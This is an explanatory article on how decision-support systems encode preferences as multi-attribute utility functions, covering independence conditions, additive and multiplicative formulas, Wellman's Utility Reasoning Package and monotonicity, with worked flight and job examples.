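# How AI decision-support systems encode a person's preferences as utilities over attributes, and where the encoding fails

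## What a preference model is and how a system uses it

A decision-support system is a computer program that helps a person choose among options such as flights, medical treatments or investments. It has to estimate what each option would lead to, which is a question of fact, and then compare those results according to what the person wants. For the comparison it uses a preference model, a set of formulas and statements from which it can work out which of two results the person would rather have. A common kind of preference model describes each option by a few features, scores each feature, and combines the scores into one number.

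The theory behind such models is called multi-attribute utility theory, and it deals with choices in which several aims conflict. *An introduction to reasoning over qualitative multi-attribute preferences* (Nunes, Miles and colleagues, 2015) traces it to a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. That book built on the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions has a utility function.

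### Attributes, outcomes and scores

An attribute is a feature by which a system describes and compares options, such as cost, travel time or years of life. In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) defines the term slightly more strictly, as a scale that measures how far a person has achieved an objective. For example, the fare in dollars is an attribute for the objective "travel cheaply". The distinction matters because some objectives, such as comfort, have no obvious scale, and somebody has to construct one before a program can use them.

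An outcome is a combination of one level for each attribute, such as a $250 fare, an 8-hour journey and one layover. A value function gives each outcome a number, so that one outcome gets a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers the first.

Suppose a traveller is choosing between two flights, which the system describes by cost, travel time and whether there is a layover. The system scores each attribute from 0 for the worst listed level to 1 for the best, and the scores for cost and time change linearly between those levels.

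| Attribute | Scores 0 at | Scores 1 at | Weight | Flight 1 | Flight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $600 | $200 | 0.5 | $250, scores 0.875 | $500, scores 0.25 |
| Travel time | 12 hours | 4 hours | 0.3 | 8 hours, scores 0.5 | 6 hours, scores 0.75 |
| Layover | one layover | nonstop | 0.2 | one layover, scores 0 | nonstop, scores 1 |

The system multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

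Flight 1: 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5875

Flight 2: 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.55

Flight 1 scores highest. An attribute's weight is how much the total rises when that attribute goes from its worst to its best listed level, so a weight of 0.5 on cost means that going from $600 to $200 adds half a point.

Weights also set rates of exchange between attributes, which are often easier to judge than the weights themselves. In the example, $400 is worth 0.5 and 8 hours are worth 0.3, so an hour is worth $30. By the same arithmetic, a nonstop flight is worth $160. Flight 2 costs $250 more but saves two hours and a layover, which are worth $220 together, so it loses by $30. A traveller who would pay more than $45 to save an hour, and who agrees with the rest of the model, should take Flight 2.

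### Choices that involve risk

The calculation above assumes that each flight's outcome is certain. Real options often have several possible outcomes, each with its own probability. Decision theorists call such an option a gamble or lottery, even when no money is at stake. Examples include having surgery and booking a flight with a tight connection.

To rank gambles, a system needs a utility function, whose expected value (the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) ranks gambles as the person would. A value function doesn't necessarily do this. Suppose Flight 1 has a 10 percent chance of a missed connection. A traveller who misses it pays $350 for another seat and arrives 12 hours after setting out. That outcome has the worst level on all three attributes, so it scores 0. If the scores are utilities, Flight 1's expected utility falls to 0.9 × 0.5875, or about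 0.529, which is below Flight 2's 0.55.

Squaring every score changes no comparison between sure outcomes, because squaring positive numbers keeps them in the same order. The squared scores are just as good a value function. But Flight 1 is now worth 0.9 × 0.345, or about 0.311, against 0.3025 for Flight 2, so Flight 1 ranks higher again. Questions about sure outcomes cannot settle which set of scores describes this traveller's attitude to the missed connection, so the system has to ask about risks as well.

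### Why the model needs structure

Elicitation is the questioning that a system or an analyst uses to learn a person's preferences. Keeney divides decision analysis into four steps: structuring the problem, quantifying the uncertainties, quantifying the decision maker's preferences, and evaluating the alternatives. In 1975 he judged quantifying preferences to be the weakest of these steps for problems with several objectives. Forty years later, Nunes and colleagues still regarded elicitation as the main difficulty. Once a system has the right function, it only has to compare numbers to rank the options.

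The simplest way to elicit a person's preferences would be to ask them to rate every possible outcome, but there can be too many to rate. Ten attributes with five levels each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, outcomes. Rating one outcome every second, day and night, would take 113 days. Most of those outcomes would match no option on offer, but if the system has to serve many future choices, no one can tell in advance which ones will come up.

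A formula like the one for the flights greatly reduces the number of scores needed. Keeney notes that for the simplest formulas, an analyst needs one function and one scaling constant, or weight, for each attribute. If there are ten attributes with five levels each, the worst and best levels are set at 0 and 1, so the person scores only the three levels in between. Thirty scores and ten weights are then enough to calculate a utility for each of the 9.8 million outcomes. The formula is valid only if the person's preferences meet independence conditions, roughly that what they want from one attribute does not depend on the others.

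Keeney also wanted questions that a person can reasonably answer, which for him meant never having to trade off more than two attributes at a time. In one of his cases, he questioned the nurse who ordered blood for the blood bank of the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. She had a liberal arts degree and no formal scientific training. He used two attributes, the percentage of requested blood that the hospital did not have and the percentage that expired unused. He checked that the independence conditions held for her and arrived at a function that he thought represented her preferences reasonably well. However, this was an easy case for the method because it involved only two attributes and a willing expert.

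### The parts of a knowledge-based system

An analyst like Keeney comes to the interview knowing which formulas exist, when each is valid, and what usually matters in a hospital. A knowledge-based system stores this kind of knowledge as explicit statements, separate from the general procedures that reason with them. *Reasoning About Preference Models* (Wellman, 1985), an MIT master's thesis, presents an early and unusually full design of this kind for preferences, the Utility Reasoning Package (URP).

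The core of URP is general knowledge of utility theory. Wellman encoded the main theorems as rules, each linking a set of independence conditions to the formula they permit. The core uses technical terms for properties, such as "monotonic-increasing" for an attribute where more is better, and contains nothing about medicine or money.

Wellman planned a layer of domain knowledge around the core, using health as his worked example. An entry in this layer defines an attribute by its name, measurement scale and description. Life-years, for example, is the number of years from now until death, on a scale from zero to some practical maximum. The layer would also hold the properties (such as longer life being better) and independence conditions that usually apply, ready-made formulas such as quality-adjusted life years, and rules connecting the facts of a case to these properties.

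The person contributes by making general statements, such as that a higher level of some attribute is better when all else is equal, or by choosing between hypothetical gambles, which narrows down the shape of the utility function. URP builds a preference model from all this information. It then looks for the best option by combining the model with probabilities for each option's results, which another program or an analyst has to provide. If the person's statements and choices fully determine the utility function, URP computes expected utilities. If they only partly determine it, URP looks for options that beat others under every utility function they allow.

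Wellman tried URP on a case from the Tufts-New England Medical Center. The patient was a 72-year-old man with a large abdominal aortic aneurysm, and his heart disease and narrowed arteries to the brain made surgery on it dangerous. The seven strategies had life expectancies from 2.7 years (no repair) to 7.4 years (testing for both other conditions, treating them surgically where indicated, then repairing the aneurysm). The hospital's analysts had maximised life expectancy. URP expresses the same criterion as two statements about the patient: that more years are better, and that he is neutral towards risk, so that a sure five years is worth the same to him as an even chance of ten years or immediate death. From these statements, URP derives a straight-line utility function and picks the 7.4-year strategy. A user who doubts that the patient is neutral towards risk can withdraw the second statement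 and see which conclusions still follow.

Much of the design had not been built by 1985. Wellman says he had implemented neither the health knowledge base nor the facility for interpreting a person's choices between gambles. For problems with several attributes, URP could find a valid formula, but a user needed another package to rank options with it. It could go from typed statements to a decision only for a single attribute. The design is still useful because it separates kinds of knowledge that many systems combine.

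### Who supplies each piece

In the flight example, someone decided to use three attributes, end the cost scale at $600, add the scores, and give cost a weight of 0.5. These decisions can come from different people. Only travellers can say what they want, but few will answer forty questions to book a flight, so a system fills the gaps from other sources.

A domain expert is a natural source for attributes and scales. Wellman gives the example of a six-category scale of physical function that health researchers had already developed. It runs from unrestricted activity to dependence on others for getting around. An expert can also say which properties nearly everyone shares. URP left the choice of attributes to its users, and Wellman concedes that any success it had might be due to their choosing the right ones.

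The developer usually chooses the formula, and sometimes unintentionally decides much more than that. MYCIN, an early medical program that recommended drugs for infections, had the single objective of covering all the likely organisms. This may have come close to what patients wanted, since most of the drugs it could recommend were fairly benign. Wellman argues that the designers of such programs still impose a preference structure, buried in the code, and that it may not match even their own views. FOLIO, an early 1980s program for selecting investment portfolios, also imposed a preference structure. Its built-in formula amounted to a weighted sum, and according to Wellman the program could not handle a client for whom a weighted sum was wrong.

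Population data can supply the weights. If a company has records of what earlier customers chose, it can estimate how their weights vary and start each new customer from the average, perhaps adjusted for age or income. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) points out that a new product or service has no such records for the task at hand.

Since 2025, researchers have also used language models to estimate trade-offs. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, tested on real flight itineraries, in which a language model reads the traveller's written priorities and proposes the weights for a sum of attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1, much as in the invented example. Arcanjo and colleagues instead have a language model estimate, from a description of the user, what that user would pay to save an hour of travel. They convert the estimate into a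 starting weight and revise it as the user makes real choices. Such estimates depend on which language model produces them and on what the prompt contains about the user, as *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports for hotel rooms.

A score of 0.5875 looks the same whichever of these sources supplied the value of time, $30 an hour. In the example, the margin between the flights is worth $30, and a value of time $15 an hour higher would remove it. The recommendation has some authority if the hourly figure is the traveller's own considered answer, but if it is an average over other people or a developer's guess, the traveller has good reason to check the figure before booking.

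### What the formula takes for granted

Even with correct weights, the model can misrepresent a person's preferences, because it makes three kinds of assumption about their form. The first is that attributes can be valued separately. The formula adds 0.075 to Flight 2's score for saving two hours, and it would add the same amount if the flight had a layover or cost twice as much. The second is monotonicity, which means that more of an attribute is always better or always worse, other things being equal. Each scale in the table runs in one direction, so a shorter journey always scores higher, even for someone who would like a longer night's sleep on the plane. The third kind concerns exceptions. A system may have conditional rules, such as one that sets the weight on cost to zero when an employer is paying, and it then assumes that each rule applies in the situations it covers and that no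 other situation needs one.

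## Independence assumptions and the formulas they permit

The sum that scored the two flights fits only travellers whose preferences about some attributes stay the same when the levels of the others change. Decision theorists distinguish several versions of this condition by what must stay the same: the ranking of levels, the rate of exchange between attributes, the attitude to risk, or the indifference to how good and bad levels are combined. For each version, a theorem gives the formula a system may use.

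### Choices without risk

A group of one or more attributes is preferentially independent of the others if the person ranks the levels in the group the same way regardless of the levels of the others. The fare meets this condition for any traveller who would rather pay $250 than $300 for the same journey, whatever its length or stops. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, gives an example that fails this condition. His formula for the value of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich includes the ratio of peanut butter to jelly, so the best thickness of peanut butter depends on how much jelly there is, and no single ranking of thicknesses holds for every sandwich.

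The condition is more demanding for a pair of attributes, because how a person ranks pairs of levels depends on how much of one attribute they would trade for the other. The traveller in the flight example values an hour at $30 with or without a layover. A second traveller considers the whole day lost if a journey includes a layover, so she would pay $40 to save an hour on a nonstop flight but only $10 on a flight with a layover. She always prefers a lower fare, a shorter journey and a nonstop flight, so each attribute by itself is preferentially independent. But she would choose a six-hour flight at $340 over an eight-hour flight at $300 if both were nonstop, and the eight-hour flight if both had a layover. Fare and time, as a pair, are therefore not preferentially independent of the layover.

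Mutual preferential independence means that every possible group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest. The first traveller's preferences satisfy it and the second's do not. When at least three attributes matter, it guarantees (with some technical conditions) that the person has an additive value function:

v = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the level of the first attribute, and v₁ is a function of that level alone, with the weight already included.

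Checking every group is unnecessary. Ten attributes form 1,022 groups, excluding the empty group and the full set, but by a theorem in the knowledge base of URP, Wellman's program, nine checks are enough. Each check pairs the same chosen attribute with a different one of the other nine and confirms that the pair is preferentially independent of the remaining attributes. For the flights, the pairs to check are fare with time and fare with layover. The independence of the third pair, time with layover, then follows from a 1968 theorem about overlapping groups by the economist W. M. Gorman.

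*Multiattribute Utility Theory (MAUT)* (Dyer, 2016) lists the technical conditions in a note. At least three attributes must be essential, meaning that they affect the person's preferences. An "Archimedean" condition rules out, roughly, an attribute so important that no amount of the others could make up for a small loss of it. A solvability condition requires, again roughly, scales fine enough that a change on one attribute can exactly offset a change on another. This last condition is harder to meet with a yes-or-no attribute such as the layover.

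With only two attributes, such as a flight's price and duration, the only groups to check are the single attributes, and preferential independence means little more than that cheaper is always better and shorter is always better. Dyer's note adds a requirement for this case, the Thomsen condition, under which certain pairs of indifferences must imply a third. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between paying $300 for 8 hours and $360 for 6, and between paying $360 for 10 hours and $420 for 8. If her preferences come from a sum, each indifference is an equation. Adding the two equations cancels the terms for $360 and for 8 hours, so she must also be indifferent between $300 for 10 hours and $420 for 6. If she would pay no more than $400 for the six-hour flight instead, no additive value function fits her answers, even though she always prefers cheaper and shorter flights.

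Rates of exchange can vary under an additive value function. Abbas objects to additive value functions on the grounds that the money needed to make up for losing some air depends on how much air there is. His objection holds for the version he writes down, a weighted sum of the raw amounts, in which every function is a straight line. A sum of curved functions can make air more valuable as it becomes scarcer. Abbas also describes a value function that multiplies one attribute by a power of the other, v = x·y^η, where η sets the trade-off. It ranks sure outcomes the same way as its logarithm, log x + η log y, which is additive.

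### Choices that involve risk

Keeney introduced a stronger condition for gambles in his 1971 paper *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*. A group of attributes is utility independent of the others if the person's ranking of gambles on the group does not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. For example, a traveller might be indifferent between a certain nine hours of travel and an even chance of four or twelve hours. Travel time meets the condition if this indifference holds at every fare, with or without a layover, and the traveller's ranking of all other gambles on time is also the same in every case.

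Keeney (1976) points out in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* that utility independence implies preferential independence, because a sure outcome is a gamble with only one possible result, but that the reverse does not hold. In one of Abbas's examples, a cancer patient choosing between chemotherapy and radiotherapy always prefers more money to less, but his ranking of financial gambles depends on his quality of life. With the best quality of life he is risk neutral, so an even chance of $1 million or nothing is worth $500,000 to him. With a poorer quality of life he becomes risk averse. According to Abbas's formula, the same gamble is worth only about $410,000 to him when his quality of life is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

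Utility independence restricts the formula because two utility functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero and unit, which are arbitrary. One function must therefore equal the other times a positive multiplier, plus a constant. If attribute 1 is utility independent of attribute 2, a change in attribute 2 can shift the utility function for attribute 1 up or down and stretch or shrink it, but cannot bend it.

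Suppose that the condition holds in both directions, and set the utility of the outcome with both attributes at their worst to 0. Let *a* be the utility of some level of attribute 1 when attribute 2 is at its worst, and *b* the utility of some level of attribute 2 when attribute 1 is at its worst. Then the utility of the two levels together has two expressions:

u = b + c·a, where c depends only on attribute 2

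u = a + d·b, where d depends only on attribute 1

Setting them equal and rearranging gives (c − 1)/b = (d − 1)/a. The left side can change only with attribute 2 and the right side only with attribute 1, so both sides must equal some constant k. Substituting c = 1 + k·b into the first line gives u = a + b + k·a·b. Keeney uses this argument as a step in his 1976 proof. After rescaling the two functions to run from 0 to 1, the formula is:

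u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₁₂u₁u₂

The three constants add up to 1. The constant k₁ is the utility when attribute 1 is at its best and attribute 2 is at its worst, and k₁₂ measures how much the attributes interact. If k₁₂ is 0, the formula is a weighted sum. If k₁ and k₂ are both 0, only the product remains, as in the quality-adjusted life year, which multiplies years of life by a score for their quality.

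### A choice that a weighted sum reverses

Suppose that someone is comparing jobs by pay and free time, each of which is worth more to her when she has the other, and that her utility function is:

u = 0.3u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.4u₁u₂

One job has the best pay but very little free time, with scores of 1 and 0.1. The other scores 0.5 on both.

First job: 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.37

Second job: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40

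She prefers the second job. A developer who assumes a weighted sum and sees that the two attributes matter equally would give each a weight of 0.5. The first job would then score 0.55 and the second 0.50, so the system would recommend the wrong job even though all four attribute scores were correct.

It would be natural to conclude that this person's preferences are not additive, but for sure outcomes they are. Multiplying u by 40/9 and adding 1 turns the formula into a product:

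1 + (40/9)u = (1 + (4/3)u₁) × (1 + (4/3)u₂)

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so log(1 + (4/3)u₁) + log(1 + (4/3)u₂) is an additive value function for the same person. With natural logarithms, it gives the first job 0.97 and the second 1.02, which is the right order.

The developer's mistake was adding functions derived from questions about gambles. A level of pay has a utility of 0.5 if the person regards it as equal to an even chance of the best and the worst pay, with free time fixed. Questions about exchanges between sure outcomes lead to the logarithmic scale instead. When that scale is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the same level of pay scores about 0.60, and the level of free time with a utility of 0.1 scores about 0.15. With these scores, the developer's equal weights rank the jobs correctly, giving the first 0.57 and the second 0.60. A system that ranks only sure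 options can therefore use a sum for this person if it also asks about sure options, but a system that ranks gambles has to keep the product term.

Even when both attributes are amounts of money, preferences can be additive for sure payments and still fail utility independence. Abbas considers a person who values payments this year and next year by their sum, after discounting next year's. If this person's utility for the total is exponential, a standard curve for someone whose aversion to risk doesn't change with wealth, the utility function is a product of one function for each year. If the utility is logarithmic, it isn't such a product, because the person's willingness to gamble with this year's payment depends on next year's payment.

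### When a sum is right for gambles

Additive independence is the condition that justifies a weighted sum of utilities. It holds if the person's preferences among gambles depend only on the probabilities of each attribute's levels taken separately, and not on which levels occur together. The job example shows what this requires. Consider two gambles:

- an even chance of the best on both attributes or the worst on both
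- an even chance of the best pay with the worst free time, or the worst pay with the best free time

Both gambles give an even chance of the best or worst pay and an even chance of the most or least free time, so additive independence requires the person to be indifferent between them. But the first gamble, which pairs the best pay with the most free time and the worst pay with the least, has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The second, which pairs the best pay with the least free time and the worst pay with the most, has 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. The difference of 0.2 is half the interaction constant. An equal-weight sum gives both gambles 0.5.

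A company that books thousands of trips a year might well be indifferent to whether the expensive flights are also the slow ones, if it cares only about the average total cost of a trip and counts each hour of an employee's time at $30. Such indifference is less plausible for an individual's health and wealth. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013; first published in 1995) gives an example in which a person has a utility of 5 for being healthy and wealthy, 2 for health alone, 1 for wealth alone and 0 for neither. Health is always better than illness and wealth is always better than poverty, which is enough to make each attribute utility independent of the other when both have only two levels. But the person is not indifferent between two gambles that each give a one-half probability of health and a one-half probability of wealth. If all four states are equally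 likely, the expected utility is 2, while an even chance of both or neither gives 2.5.

With more than two attributes, the difference between single attributes and groups matters again. The table gives the formulas for three attributes and the number of constants to elicit for ten attributes, in addition to the ten single-attribute functions.

| Condition | Formula for three attributes | Constants for ten |
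|---|---|---|
| Each single attribute is utility independent of the rest | Multilinear: u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃ | 1,022 |
| Every group is utility independent of the rest | Multiplicative: 1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂)(1 + kk₃u₃), or else additive | 10 |
| The attributes are additively independent | Additive: u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ | 9 |

In the multiplicative formula, k can be calculated from the other constants without asking the person another question. Setting every attribute to its best level gives the equation 1 + k = (1 + kk₁)(1 + kk₂)(1 + kk₃). The interaction between any two attributes is k times the product of their constants, so if one pair interacts, every pair does, and in the same direction. The formula therefore cannot represent someone for whom pay and free time reinforce each other while pay and job security partly replace each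 other.

The multiplicative formula doesn't fit the second traveller either. Suppose her overall utility is 0.5u₁ + 0.1u₂ + 0.1u₃ + 0.3u₂u₃, where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are her utilities for fare, time and layover. Each attribute is utility independent of the other two, so the multilinear formula applies. But time interacts with layover while fare interacts with neither, which the multiplicative formula rules out. The multilinear formula would suit a system with ten attributes poorly, since few people would answer a thousand questions to describe one or two interactions.

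### Functions over small groups

A better solution is to keep the sum but let some of its terms depend on more than one attribute. For the second traveller, one function can score the fare and another can score time and layover together. The fare keeps its old scale, worth 0.5 at $200 and 0 at $600. The joint function comes from the formula above:

| Travel time | One layover | Nonstop |
|---|---|---|
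| 4 hours | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 6 hours | 0.075 | 0.40 |
| 8 hours | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 12 hours | 0 | 0.10 |

For the second traveller, Flight 1 ($250, eight hours, with a layover) scores 0.4375 + 0.05 = 0.4875, and Flight 2 ($500, six hours, nonstop) scores 0.125 + 0.40 = 0.525. She prefers Flight 2 by a margin worth $30, the same margin by which the first traveller preferred Flight 1. No set of weights on three separate attributes could describe how the amount she would pay to save an hour changes between the two columns.

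This flexibility requires fairly few extra numbers. With ten attributes of five levels each, a sum of single-attribute functions needs ten tables of five entries, or 50 numbers. (Setting the worst level of each attribute to 0 reduces this to the 40 answers counted earlier.) If the attributes fall into five separate pairs that interact, the system needs five tables of 25 entries, or 125 numbers, which is still far fewer than the 9.8 million outcomes.

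Groups do not have to be separate. Add a fourth attribute to the flights: whether the airline sends checked bags through to the destination. This matters if there is a layover and hardly at all if there isn't, so it interacts with the layover, as travel time does. But once the traveller knows whether there is a layover, she may have no reason to care whether the quick journeys are also the ones with good baggage handling. Bacchus and Grove study this condition, called conditional additive independence. Two groups of attributes satisfy it, given the remaining attributes, if they are additively independent whenever those remaining attributes are fixed. They state that the condition holds exactly when the utility function is a sum of two functions, one over the first group and the remaining attributes, and one over the second group and the remaining attributes. At a given fare, the traveller's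 utility is then:

u = g(time, layover) + h(layover, bags)

Bacchus and Grove also show how to read such formulas from a diagram. Each attribute is a point, and a line joins two attributes if the person cares about how their levels are combined even when everything else is fixed. They prove that every utility function has a diagram that records exactly its conditional additive independencies. The formula needs one function for each set of points that are all joined to one another, counting only sets to which no other point can be added. In the flight diagram, lines join time to layover and layover to bags, and the fare has no lines, so there are three functions.

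The diagram misses some useful structure. If a utility function is f(x, y) + g(y, z) + h(x, z), every attribute interacts with every other, so the diagram is a triangle and suggests a single table over all three. With five levels per attribute, that table has 125 entries, while the three pair tables have 75 in total. The generalized additive form covers this case too, because it is a sum of functions over any collection of attribute groups, which may overlap. Bacchus and Grove show that this form is valid exactly when the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities within every group.

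In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (2006), Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues credit the model to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. They note that it can represent any utility function, because a single group containing all the attributes always works. The form therefore becomes an assumption only when someone specifies which groups are enough, and it saves effort only if those groups are small. It also makes expected utility easier to calculate. A program needs only the probabilities within each group, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Bacchus and Grove point out that product formulas lack this advantage, even though they too need few numbers.

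### Why overlapping functions need calibration

When two functions share an attribute, their separate values are partly arbitrary. Adding 0.05 to every nonstop entry in the time-and-layover table and subtracting 0.05 from every nonstop entry in the layover-and-bags table leaves each flight's total unchanged, so both sets of tables represent the same preferences. The amount can be any number, and it can differ for each level of the shared attribute. Asking the traveller for "the value of a six-hour nonstop flight" in one table is therefore not a well-defined question, because part of the value of flying nonstop could be in either table.

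An elicitation method can remove the ambiguity by choosing a reference level for each attribute. Suppose that the reference journey takes eight hours and the reference baggage service sends bags through. At a given fare, the utility of any flight is then:

u(time, layover, bags) = u(time, layover, through) + u(8 hours, layover, bags) − u(8 hours, layover, through)

The subtraction removes what the first two terms count twice. Every term on the right is the utility of a complete flight, so the traveller can answer questions about it. The first term becomes the table for time and layover, and the difference between the other two becomes the table for layover and bags. A different reference level would give different tables with the same totals.

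Most questions can still be about a few attributes at a time. With bags checked through and the fare fixed, a system can ask what probability p would make the traveller indifferent between a six-hour nonstop flight and a gamble with probability p of the best combination of time and layover and 1 − p of the worst. The answer places that flight's entry between the best and worst entries in its table. Two further questions compare those best and worst entries with gambles on the best and worst flights overall, which puts the table on the common scale. Without them, the answers would give the shape of each function but not how much it matters compared with the others. Boutilier and colleagues use an easier kind of local gamble question, whose answers give only an upper or lower bound on a number in the model.

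### Deriving the formula by theorem

URP derived the formula from the user's assertions, using a knowledge base of 22 independence conditions and formulas and the theorems that link them. One of these theorems is also the building block for the main result of Keeney's 1976 paper. It applies when two groups of attributes overlap, neither contains the other, and each is utility independent of everything outside it. Five further groups are then also utility independent of everything outside them: the union of the two groups, their intersection, the attributes in exactly one of them, and each group minus the other. For example, if fare and time together are utility independent of the other attributes, and so are time and layover together, then so are fare, time and layover individually, fare and layover together, and all three together.

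URP applied such theorems by working backwards from a goal. To show that attributes 1, 2 and 3 were utility independent of attributes 4 and 5, it looked for two overlapping groups that together made up the first three. The only such pairs are {1, 2} with {2, 3}, {1, 2} with {1, 3}, and {1, 3} with {2, 3}. The program then tried to establish the conditions for one of these pairs from the user's assertions or by applying further theorems.

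Wellman demonstrated this by extending the case of the 72-year-old man with the aneurysm to five attributes: years of life, whether he has a disabling stroke, the pain and discomfort of each of two operations (one on the arteries to the brain and one on the heart), and financial cost. At first the user asserts that preferences about any four of these are utility independent of the fifth. From these five assertions, URP derives the multiplicative formula.

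The user then has second thoughts. A patient who expects to live longer might accept more pain now to reduce the risk of a stroke, and a patient who has already had a disabling stroke might weigh pain against years of life differently. So the user withdraws two of the assertions, and URP withdraws the multiplicative formula with them. The user replaces them with two weaker ones:

- preferences about the discomfort of both operations and cost do not depend on years of life or stroke
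- preferences about years of life, the discomfort of the heart operation and cost do not depend on stroke or the discomfort of the other operation

The two groups share cost and the discomfort of the heart operation, so by Keeney's theorem that pair is utility independent of the other three attributes. URP can now use either of two valid formulas. A multilinear formula over all five attributes needs 30 independent constants. A two-level formula, which first combines the attributes within each group and then combines the results, needs seven. URP selects the formula with fewer constants.

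URP can list the theorems it used, and the derivation guarantees that the formula follows from the assertions, but not that the assertions are true. The program may detect an assertion that contradicts the others, but it won't detect one that misdescribes the patient without contradicting anything. Wellman also says that URP never checks the technical restrictions attached to some theorems, such as the requirement that attributes be essential, and that he did not record all of them. A false assertion can lead to other false conclusions, since one application of Keeney's theorem derives five conclusions from two assertions. Checking an assertion requires asking the person to make further, carefully chosen comparisons.

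Sometimes a person's answers reveal that an independence assumption is wrong. In the job example, a system that wrongly assumed additive independence might still elicit the constants properly, by asking about the best pay with the least free time and then the reverse. Both answers would be 0.3, but the constants in an additive formula must add up to 1. The missing 0.4 is the interaction that the formula leaves out. Many programs automatically rescale weights to add up to 1, which would turn both constants into 0.5 and hide the discrepancy.

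A false assumption doesn't always lead to a bad recommendation, and Keeney's 1971 paper discussed using these formulas as approximations when their conditions fail. Regret measures the damage as the utility a person loses by taking the recommended option instead of the best one available. In the job example, the equal-weight sum reverses the choice, for a regret of 0.03. Her regret is at most 0.1 for sure options, which happens when the system treats the best pay with no free time as equal to two middling levels and picks the first. For gambles, the limit is 0.2, the difference between the two even-chance gambles above. These limits depend on the size of the interaction, which a system that assumes a sum doesn't need to measure.

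## Monotonicity: assuming that more is always better or always worse

Independence conditions determine how a system may combine scores, but not which levels of an attribute should score highly. For fares, journey times and many other attributes, systems assume monotonicity, meaning that more is always better or always worse. A booking site can assume, without asking, that a traveller prefers a lower fare. Once it has a direction for every attribute, it can discard any flight that is worse than another on at least one attribute and better on none, even if it doesn't know how much each attribute matters to the traveller.

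### What the assumption asserts

A person's preferences increase monotonically in an attribute if she prefers any higher level *a* to any lower level *b*, whatever the levels of the other attributes, written here as z:

v(a, z) > v(b, z) for every z

For an attribute such as fare, where less is better, the inequality points the other way.

Requiring higher levels to be better "for every z" also assumes preferential independence for that attribute, because the ranking of its levels is then the same at every z. Wellman notes this about his own example, the assertion that a patient prefers a longer life, other things being equal. "Other things being equal" only requires the other attributes to stay the same during the comparison. Unless their levels are restricted, the assertion covers all of them, including states of health so bad that the patient would rather die sooner.

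Preferential independence doesn't imply monotonicity. For example, someone who likes a hotel room less the further its temperature is from 20°C may rank temperatures the same way in every hotel.

Many systems need only a weaker version, with ≥ in place of >, under which more is never worse. This version allows for a traveller who wants the airline to send her bags through when there is a layover and is indifferent when there isn't, because her preference never reverses.

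### Which scales have a direction

A monotonicity assertion makes sense only if the numbers on the scale have a meaningful order. Wellman's attribute definitions record the type of each scale, which determines how the numbers can change without losing their meaning. If a system numbers airlines from 1 to 5, any other numbering would work equally well, so "higher is better" is meaningless.

On an ordinal scale, such as the six categories of physical function, the numbers can change in any way that keeps the categories in order. Such a change preserves whether utility rises or falls along the scale, but not the shape of the utility function. For example, recoding the categories 1 to 6 as 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 turns a straight line into a curve, so a statement about risk aversion on this scale has no fixed meaning. Scales such as dollars or years allow only a change of unit, which preserves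 both direction and shape.

Reversing an attribute's scale also reverses the direction of preference. The physical-function scale originally ran from 1 for the best state to 6 for the worst. Wellman planned to reverse the numbering so that utility would increase with the number. A program that applied his assertion to data recorded on the original scale would treat dependence on others as the best state. Replacing a journey's hours with its average speed has the same effect on the direction of preference.

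### What directions alone can settle

Suppose that two more flights join the original pair.

| | Fare | Travel time | Layover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 | $250 | 8 hours | one layover |
| Flight 2 | $500 | 6 hours | nonstop |
| Flight 3 | $300 | 9 hours | one layover |
| Flight 4 | $550 | 6 hours | one layover |

Flight 1 dominates Flight 3 because it is cheaper and faster and has the same number of stops. Lowering Flight 3's fare to Flight 1's $250 improves it, and then shortening the journey to Flight 1's 8 hours improves it again. Flight 2 dominates Flight 4 in the same way. The other four pairs can't be ranked this way, because each flight in the pair is better on something. But the system can still discard Flights 3 and 4 without knowing any weights or assuming that the attributes add up. The two travellers from the earlier examples, who would pay different amounts to save an hour,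 would both agree with discarding them and would disagree only about Flights 1 and 2.

When neither of two options dominates the other, rough information about trade-offs can still settle the choice. Suppose a traveller's preferences are additive, and she would pay at most $40 to save an hour and at most $165 for a nonstop flight. Flight 2 saves her two hours and a layover, which together are worth at most $245 to her, but it costs $250 more than Flight 1. The system can therefore recommend Flight 1 without knowing her exact weights.

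Dominance settles fewer pairs as the number of attributes grows. If the attributes were unrelated and there were no ties, it would settle one pair in four with three attributes, but only one in 512 with ten. Dominance is even rarer in markets, because a flight that is better in other ways usually costs more.

### Dominance between gambles

When only one attribute matters, monotonicity can also be enough to rank some gambles. If one treatment gives at least as high a chance as another of surviving any given length of time, anyone who prefers a longer life should accept it, whatever their attitude to risk. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and URP had a library of routines that tested for it.

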